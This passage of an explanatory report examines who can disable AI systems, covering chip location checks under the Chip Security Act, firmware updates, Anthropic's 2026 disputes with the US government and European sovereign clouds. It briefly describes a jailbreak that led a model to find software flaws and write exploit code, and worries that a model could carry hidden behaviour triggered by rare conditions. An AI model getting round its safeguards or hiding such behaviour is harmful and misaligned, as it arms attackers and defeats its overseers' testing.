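NVIDIA later told Reuters that no feature of its chips would let the company "or a remote actor" disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. No public evidence contradicts this, but outsiders can't fully confirm it because much of the firmware is closed.

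The argument is persuasive against a secret switch in the hardware, but it also raises a problem for NVIDIA's ordinary firmware. The company's signing key is a single point of failure too, and a thief who had it could sign a disabling update. NVIDIA accepts that risk because chips without signed updates would be riskier. The thief would still need somebody to install the update, whereas the kind of switch Reber describes would work without anyone's cooperation.

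The denial can also be true without changing the timeline above. An accelerator that fails attestation still works, and would run any model whose key did not depend on passing attestation.

### The Chip Security Act

Some members of the US Congress want to know where exported chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

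Representative Bill Huizenga's Chip Security Act has changed a good deal since it was introduced. The table compares *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the text offered in June for the annual defence bill.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Exported AI chips must have location verification | Exporters must have a reliable way to verify whether chips have gone illegally to a destination of concern |
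| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible technique for verifying location | Inspections, attestations by reliable companies, or location signals, among others |
| Disabling chips | The government must study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips | No such study; nothing directs the government to require a kill switch or geofencing |
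| Changes to hardware | Not excluded | Nothing mandates them for location checks |

Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The June text also leaves chips inside the United States alone.

A location signal works by timing a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server at a known place. The chip signs the reply with its own key, so no other machine can answer for it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip whose signed reply arrives after one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a research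 centre at Georgetown University, for a figure of about 20 miles at best. Either would usually be enough to tell Frankfurt from Shenzhen, but not to tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

The advocates argue that such a check can't become a kill switch, because software that reports a location cannot alter the chip's work. They also quote NVIDIA's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". NVIDIA's post actually says "optional software features", which is awkward for supporters of a legal requirement.

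They overstate the legal protection too. They say that the Act forbids kill switches, but the June text provides only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require one. This is weaker than a ban, and the same list of provisions preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. Still, the drafters have moved away from disabling chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned about a kill switch or deliberately reduced performance because of a study in the earlier bill, and the June text drops that study.

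The chip industry objected mainly on practical grounds. In March 2026 its American trade body, SIA (2026), opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. Later that month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. NVIDIA belongs to the trade body, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that the company's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing.

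When NVIDIA announced its monitoring software in December 2025, it said the software was opt-in and could not modify the accelerators' settings. On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software, Fleet Intelligence, for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI accelerators. Fleet Intelligence, which by then covered more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators, lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency. NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start.

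By 9 December the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

If the hospital's provider were a neocloud outside the United States, NVIDIA's requirement would not by itself stop any servers. Under the June text, a failed location check could lead to a report to the export-control agency, but the model would keep running in the meantime. A stricter system could release the data key only after a successful location check, so a server in the wrong country or with a broken network connection could not start the model. Most of the technology for this exists, but neither version of the Act requires it. The later discussion of shared off switches covers even stricter proposals for chips that need a regularly renewed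 licence, possibly controlled by several states.

### Accepting or refusing updates

An operator that owns its servers can refuse firmware updates, which prevents anyone from disabling the servers through an update. The signatures on old firmware remain valid, so the operator can store the files and reinstall them on its existing machines without asking the vendor, unless a device has already raised the minimum version it accepts.

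However, the known flaws remain, and they become easier to exploit once the vendor releases a patch, because attackers can compare the old and new firmware to find them. An operator that had refused the MegaRAC patch to stay independent of AMI would have left its controllers exposed to attackers who were already breaking into others. It could reduce the danger by cutting the controllers off from every outside network, but the provider's own staff still need some way to reach them. This isolation is one of the attractions of a disconnected cloud.

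Updating in stages is usually a better compromise. If the provider installs version 12 on 50 of the hospital's 100 servers and waits two weeks before updating the rest, a faulty or hostile update that causes failures in that time disables only half the service. However, the other 50 servers remain exposed to the old flaw for two more weeks, and the release policy has to accept both versions.

The hospital has little say in any of this on rented machines, but it can ask the provider for a contract that sets a deadline for urgent firmware repairs and lets the hospital see which version each server runs. It can also ask whoever controls the release policy for notice before the minimum version rises. In the timeline, 60 days' notice from the announcement of the flaw would have given the provider time to install version 12 on day 42 with no loss of service. If attackers had already been using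 the flaw, however, they could have kept exploiting it during those 60 days on any server the provider had not yet updated.

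## What a model developer can switch off, and what a government can order

A model developer can stop answering requests to a service it runs, but it may be unable to reach a copy it has delivered into a customer's closed network. Two disputes in 2026 between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US government illustrate this difference. In June the government barred foreigners from using two hosted models, and every customer lost access to them within hours. In the other dispute, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might switch off Claude during a military operation, although Anthropic could not reach the copies on military networks.

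### Hosted models and installed copies

Suppose the hospital gives up its own copy of the model and subscribes to the developer's service. Its software sends each request, with a credential identifying the hospital, to an API, the interface through which programs use the service. The weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can cancel the credential, withdraw the model from everyone or replace it with a new version overnight.

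It can also refuse particular requests. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect activity Anthropic considers harmful, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025 this version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a small and apparently unintended lockout, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to adapt the service to the agency's work.

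Customers can also use Claude through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Foundry service. The cloud provider can then cut them off too, and Anthropic can still withdraw the model from all three.

The Pentagon has used a separate set of models, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it before approving it. Once installed, the model stays the same until somebody replaces it with a newly trained one. Its monitoring software scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

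Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

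Three days later, on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that evening. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

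Anthropic cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Business customers made the problem harder, because a company's internal software may send requests to a model on behalf of hundreds of employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that such indirect use by foreign staff could also count as an export.

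The law firm advised customers to look for programs that still called the two models and reroute those calls. A hospital using Fable 5 could have switched to Opus 4.8 fairly quickly, but its staff might have had to test the older model on patient records before trusting its summaries. Software that automatically adopted the newest model would have been exposed to the shutdown even if nobody at the hospital had chosen Fable 5.

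### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government acted after learning of a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) found by researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and one of the hosts of its models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused.

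A source close to the company disputed this, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request seriously enough. Both sources were anonymous, so the public cannot tell who is right about the calls.

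Anthropic objected mainly that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no leading developer could release anything new, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible. The company also complained that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

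Anthropic later reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested, including its less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the results are hard to reconcile with administration officials' claim, reported by Fox Business, that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

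### How access returned

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 remained blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter granting this permission, which also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

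In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security weaknesses, report malicious activity to the government and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company will give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and set aside computing capacity for government research.

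Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. But it blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

Because Anthropic hosted Fable 5, the same control that let it cut off every customer also let it fix the problem for all of them at once by adding this filter. If customers had been running their own copies, each would have had to install the filter, and some might have refused.

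The government's influence extended to unreleased models. On the day of the partial return, OpenAI said it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The administration had requested this. Such a delay causes much less disruption than a recall, because OpenAI's customers lost nothing they already had.

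### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It can send these letters privately and without the public consultation that new rules normally require. According to Just Security, it had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

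A foreigner who uses a hosted model may not have received an export at all, because the user gets only answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

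The department could reply that a user can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which is asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on releases to foreigners within the United States, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code.

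Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, and says the weights themselves fit export law best. If Anthropic sent a copy of the weights to a hospital in Canada, that would clearly be an export. But export law would then give the government little power to switch the model off, because Anthropic would no longer control the copy. With a hosted model, the government can get an immediate shutdown, but its legal authority is much less certain.

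Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to settle the question. One of its customers, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. A company may prefer to obey an order of doubtful legality and negotiate, especially if it hopes to go public within months.

### The Pentagon's fear of a kill switch

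Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in late 2025, when the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

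Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so it had to sue in two courts.

The technical case for the designation rested on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

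Anthropic's head of public-sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said under oath that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. Ramasamy added that installed models do not change by themselves and that Anthropic cannot read the prompts. Newsday reported that Anthropic also told the appeals court in Washington in April that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

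The government did not dispute this at a hearing in San Francisco on 24 March. According to S&P Global, its lawyer conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though an audit was under way. Judge Rita Lin asked why a supplier that asked questions would be suspected of planning to "build in a kill switch".

In his second declaration, dated the same day, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off remotely and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government said in a later filing that real-time access to installed models was not its "true concern".

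### The dispute over future versions

The government revised its argument to say that Anthropic might train unwanted behaviour into the next version of Claude and deliver it without warning. The government could not show that Anthropic had ever tried this, and relied mainly on its loss of trust in the company. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a customer that doesn't trust a supplier can stop buying from it.

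Two of the three appeals judges took the revised argument seriously. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying at the 19 May hearing that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". He suggested setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon would still depend on an opaque model. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation a "spectacular overreach".

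The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin also ruled that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Many military suppliers could hide something in an update, Lin observed, but Anthropic differed from them in having asked questions and disagreed publicly.

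On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read that law more broadly, holding that "any person" can pose a supply-chain risk by manipulating a product to deny its function, even with a good motive. The majority responded to Anthropic's point about the kill switch by saying that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber".

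Henderson argued in her dissent that the law covers deliberate and deceptive acts, not open insistence on a contract term. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

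The rulings conflict much more on the law than on the technology. Neither depends on Anthropic being able to shut down an installed model. The majority in Washington was right that a customer eventually needs new versions, but the customer decides whether to install each one and can test it first. Testing may not catch everything, since a model could behave normally until a rare condition occurred. This is a reason to test every developer's models carefully, not just Anthropic's.

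Federal agencies shut off their own access to Claude while the courts considered whether Anthropic might turn it off. The office that manages the federal workforce blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon ordered its own units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose this ban.

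### What each arrangement leaves the developer able to do

The developer's power depends on where the model runs and who holds the key to an installed copy. The middle column below covers the case where the hospital's servers need the developer's approval to decrypt the weights.

| | Hosted service | Installed copy, developer controls the key | Installed copy, customer controls the key |
|---|---|---|---|
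| Withdraw access | Within minutes or hours | When a server restarts or has to renew its permission | No |
| Refuse particular requests | Yes, under rules it can change at any time | Only as the delivered model and software already do | The same |
| Change the model | At any time | Only if the customer installs a new version | The same |
| Withhold new versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of an order to the developer to cut the customer off | The service stops | Servers stop as they need the key | The model keeps running, without new versions |

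The right-hand column is close to the Pentagon's position. If a developer normally delivered a new version every three months and then stopped, the hospital would be four versions behind after a year, but its servers would still summarise records as well as before. That might be acceptable for a hospital, but perhaps not for a military that needs to keep up with its opponents' AI, or for anyone relying on the model to find the newest kinds of software flaw.

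Even if the developer can't stop an installed copy, a government can still order the cloud provider or the customer to stop it. The hospital's copy would be hardest to stop if the hospital and its provider were both outside that government's authority.

### What a lawful shut-off procedure would need

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay published days before the directive. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei would let the government block a model if outside experts assessed it and found "unacceptable risks". He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

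The June directive met few of these conditions. The Commerce Department judged the evidence, wrote the order and decided when to lift it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. No published standard defined how dangerous a jailbreak had to be to justify an order.

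Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first criterion. A government could use such a scale, though letting developers do all the scoring of their own models would be unwise.

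Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under its terms, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also had reason to worry that companies evaluating models would need no licence and that the law would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

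The draft set a higher bar than Amodei's essay had, because a model could present an unacceptable risk, such as making it much easier to attack hospitals, even if no one could prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Requiring a court's approval is easier to defend. A judge could have asked the Commerce Department in June why it needed to cut off every foreigner, and whether other models could do the same things. Courts can issue temporary orders within days or hours, so a dangerous model need not keep running for months during judicial review. A statute could also let the government act first in an emergency, with the order expiring unless a court confirmed it within, say, a week.

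The wording of an order matters as much as who approves it. The June directive sorted users by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, but the eventual remedy was a filter on one type of request. Officials might have arrived at the filter sooner if a procedure had required them to ask what the developer could technically do and to consider narrower measures first. Anthropic might still have needed some days to build the filter, and the government could reasonably have restricted the riskiest functions in the meantime.

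Customers would also need protection. The Pentagon gave its own units up to 180 days to replace Claude, while Fable 5's customers lost it within hours. A statute could require a transition period for hospitals and other essential services whenever a delay was safe enough. If a model was helping attackers break into computers, even a few days might be too long, and hospitals would need a second model that their staff had already tested.

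## Sovereign clouds and disconnected systems

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service whose seller promises to limit the control that foreign companies and governments have over it. One product sold under this label mainly changes who watches when an engineer logs in, while another runs in the customer's own building with no outside connection. Suppose the hospital network is in Germany and wants its model to keep running even if the US government orders American companies to stop serving it. The value of each product depends on which forms of American control it blocks.

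### What American law can compel

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, governs access to data. A provider under American jurisdiction must preserve or hand over customer data it possesses or controls, even if it stores the data abroad. Investigators still need a warrant or another order under existing law. The provider can ask a judge to cancel a demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would break the law of a country, such as Britain, that has a data-access agreement with the United States.

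Microsoft executives told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that the company could not guarantee that French citizens' data in European data centres was safe from American agencies, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*. AWS and Google are subject to the same American law.

The American government can stop a service through sanctions, as it did against the International Criminal Court, or through export controls, as it did in June 2026 when Anthropic had to withdraw two models. The CLOUD Act does not give it this power. American sanctions usually bind American companies and their foreign branches, but often not a separate company incorporated abroad. Export controls can apply to American software and chips no matter who holds them. A European company running American software may therefore be fairly safe from sanctions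 but still exposed to export controls.

### Microsoft's Data Guardian

Data Guardian applies to Microsoft's ordinary European data centres, so the hospital would not have to move anything. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* describes the first version, in which Microsoft employees living in Europe would approve and monitor every remote login by the company's engineers to the systems that hold European customers' data.

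On 20 October 2026 Microsoft announced a stronger version for customers in the European Union and the European Free Trade Association. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a European partner company will oversee the logins and that a tool called Production Touch Ledger will record them so that any alteration can be detected. An outside company is a better witness than Microsoft's employees, who depend on Microsoft for their jobs.

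In the same announcement, Microsoft made its external key management, previously in preview, generally available. It also introduced a Sovereign Control Panel, which shows customers the gaps in their protection. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reports that the panel will help customers assess how easily they could move a system elsewhere. The panel may be the most useful of the new tools for a customer worried about shutdown.

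None of them removes Microsoft's ability to shut down the service. Microsoft can suspend a subscription without logging in to the servers, so the European partner would probably have nothing to oversee. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promised in April 2025 that the company would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The commitment is serious, but a court case can take weeks, and Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours.

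### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

Amazon built a second cloud instead of adding controls to its existing one. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in January 2026 with data centres in the German state of Brandenburg. Turner describes it as physically and legally separate from the rest of AWS.

The separation extends to the systems customers need for signing in. AWS (2026) lists separate systems for identity, billing and measuring customers' usage. AWS also planned separate name servers, which translate web addresses into network addresses, and a European root certificate authority, which issues the certificates that computers use to recognise one another, according to its *Design approach*. If any of these were in Virginia, a broken connection across the Atlantic could lock the hospital out of working servers in Brandenburg.

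Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure* makes the strongest promise about any of the four designs, that the cloud can continue "indefinitely" if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Authorised employees who live in the EU have their own access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain the cloud. AWS also says the cloud has no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU.

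CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* points out that buyers will want to test the claim in practice. The source code would let European engineers repair AWS's own software, but it presumably doesn't include the firmware of NVIDIA's accelerators, and it wouldn't help them replace a broken chip. It is therefore believable that the cloud could run "indefinitely" after losing its connection, but doubtful that it could do so if all American supplies ended.

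A lost connection is also a different problem from an order that the company obeys. When AWS launched its European cloud, InfoQ (2026) reported that a commentator, Sebastian Vogelsang, had asked what would prevent a "remote kill switch" if AWS's head office or the American government wanted the infrastructure disabled. AWS's answer is partly organisational. Only EU residents located in the EU run the service day to day, and all five members of its advisory board are EU citizens. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the board is legally required to act in the best interest of the European cloud.

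However, the board's role is only advisory, and AWS counts just two of its five members as independent of Amazon, which still owns the business. If Amazon passed on an American order to close the hospital's account, the managers in Germany might refuse and a German court might support them, but nobody has tested this. AWS has said that the cloud would keep operating even under American restrictions, and a customer could cite that statement in court.

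### American software under local ownership

In a third arrangement, a European company owns and runs the cloud using an American company's software. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's services to the French public sector and to providers of essential services. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, has a similar agreement with Microsoft for the German public sector. S3NS, owned by the French defence and technology company Thales, runs Google's cloud software.

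The French companies designed their services around SecNumCloud, a set of security requirements from the French agency ANSSI. Version 3.2 includes rules on ownership as well as technology:

- The provider must have its headquarters in the EU.
- No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of the capital or votes, and such shareholders together may hold no more than 39 percent.
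- An outside supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data.
- The provider must be able to keep operating the service by itself.

These rules address the weakness in AWS's design. Microsoft can't order Bleu's administrators to suspend a hospital's account, because it neither employs them nor controls the company. An American sanctions order addressed to Microsoft could affect Bleu only through its contract with Microsoft.

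The contract still matters a great deal because Microsoft writes the software. If the US government banned further deliveries, the hospital's servers would keep running on the version Bleu already had, but without new security fixes. Microsoft promised in 2025 to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use it in an emergency. Bleu's engineers would then have to maintain a huge codebase they didn't write, and it is hard to know how well they would manage. Microsoft's announcement of the French and German arrangements gives no figure for how long either cloud could run without Microsoft.

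### Disconnected installations

Azure Local is a version of Microsoft's cloud software that runs on servers in the customer's own building. It comes in two forms, and only one works without a connection to Microsoft.

In the ordinary form, the management plane stays in Microsoft's cloud, and the installation must contact that cloud at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines continue to run normally, but the customer can't create new ones until contact resumes, according to Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ*. The hospital could therefore keep its model running after a cut-off but could not replace a virtual machine that failed.

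AI services often run in containers. Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's system for managing containers, uses certificates that are valid for 30 days. Microsoft warns that a cluster "may cease to function" after 30 days offline, and the customer may have to delete and reinstall it. A missed certificate renewal can therefore stop a running system as well as prevent one from starting.

The disconnected form moves the management plane into the customer's building. The hospital would then have its own copy of the Azure portal and its own administrator roles and key vault, all on its own machines. Microsoft could not suspend the hospital's administrators remotely, because their permissions would no longer be in Microsoft's cloud.

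Microsoft still has a role in a disconnected system. Under the procedure in its *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local*, the hospital needs an active Azure subscription and Microsoft's approval. It downloads more than 250 gigabytes of software and a small licence file, and pays monthly under an annual term. If it chooses full isolation, its staff have to carry updates in and error logs out by hand. Microsoft does not state in these instructions what happens to running machines when a licence lapses. The hospital should get the answer in writing before it buys, because if the machines stop, it can operate independently only until the licence expires.

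Computer Weekly's *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn’t* (March 2026) argued that a product customers can buy only with Microsoft's permission should not be called sovereign. It also reported that, in the February release, Azure Kubernetes Service did not work in fully isolated installations, the disconnected version was limited to 16 servers, or about one rack, and the larger version needed a permanent connection to Microsoft.

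Under that limit, the hospital would have to divide its 100 servers among seven separate installations. Some of the technical complaints may now be less accurate than the criticism of the approval process. In July, *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* (Gaynor, 2026) still described the requirements as burdensome and recommended the product only to customers who already used Azure Local and its management tools. But in November, Microsoft began a preview that lets customers move an existing installation from connected to disconnected operation without interrupting the programs on it. Kubernetes clusters are among the things that stay in place (Microsoft, 2026).

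That option could let the hospital use the connected version, which is easier to update, in normal times and disconnect if a dispute began. But the hospital would need Microsoft's approval and the licence beforehand, since Microsoft might not be free to grant either once an American order had arrived.

Google sells isolated clouds too. The German armed forces chose one, according to heise online's *Sovereign by customer request*, and Computer Weekly reports that the British defence ministry and NATO are also customers.

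### How long each design could run

The table compares the four designs for a customer that chooses the strictest options. The last row assumes that the American supplier stops all cooperation.

| | Microsoft's cloud with Data Guardian | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Locally owned operator (Bleu, Delos, S3NS) | Disconnected Azure Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping key | Customer, in its own hardware | AWS's devices in the EU; the customer can control the key | Operator or customer, depending on the contract | Customer |
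| Administrator rights over the platform | Microsoft, with a European partner overseeing remote logins | AWS staff living in the EU | Operator | Customer |
| Updates | Microsoft writes and installs them | AWS; its EU staff have a copy of the source code | The American company writes them; the operator runs the service | Microsoft writes them; the customer carries them in |
| Spare parts | Microsoft | AWS; no stated reserve | Operator; no stated reserve | Customer and its hardware suppliers |
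| Stated running time without the supplier | None; the supplier runs the machines | "Indefinitely" without an outside connection; none without new hardware | None | None; the licence has an annual term |

Only AWS states how long its service could keep running, and its statement covers the loss of a connection, not of a supplier. The others give no figures, but that doesn't mean they would fail quickly. A locally owned operator with a large stock of spare parts might well outlast a data centre whose owner promised more.

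A shortage of spare parts would probably limit how long a hospital could run a disconnected system, if it had solved the other problems. Suppose it starts with 100 servers and 6 percent break beyond repair each year. Without replacements, about 83 would still work after three years (100 × 0.94<sup>3</sup>). To keep all 100 in service, the hospital would need about 18 spare servers at the start, adding 18 percent to its hardware cost. It might prefer to accept slower answers in the third year.

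A disconnected hospital should also check what its servers need to start. If its release policy requires attestation, it needs a verifier and reference values inside the building. If the model developer controls the data key from a service on the internet, the model can't start in an isolated installation.

### The price of isolation and the choice of models

A customer with an isolated installation has to cover costs that a shared cloud spreads among thousands of customers. Microsoft charges for Azure Local by the number of processor cores, but the hospital also has to buy the servers and employ people who can run them at night. In the preview, the local management plane alone required at least three machines with 24 cores each. Gaynor warns of additional costs and licensing restrictions for disconnected customers. A customer can reduce the expense considerably by keeping only its most important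 system in the isolated installation and everything else in an ordinary cloud.

Customers may sacrifice more in their choice of AI models. In February 2026 Microsoft offered large models for disconnected systems only to customers it considered qualified (Phillips, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*). In November it made Foundry Local, its software for running models on site, generally available on Azure Local. Customers can choose from a catalogue or bring their own model. Microsoft is also adding support for servers with NVIDIA's B300 accelerators, so customers can run larger models.

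Some products still depend on a connection. GitHub Enterprise Local, Microsoft's system for storing and managing program code on site, works offline, but programmers need a connection to use it with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Without one, they have to use whatever model runs on their own hardware.

The developers of the strongest American models mostly sell access to a hosted service, so a disconnected hospital would probably use a model with published weights. The best of these are Chinese. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. This slightly overstates their performance, because the best of them are some months behind the strongest American models, but the difference may not matter for summarising patient records.

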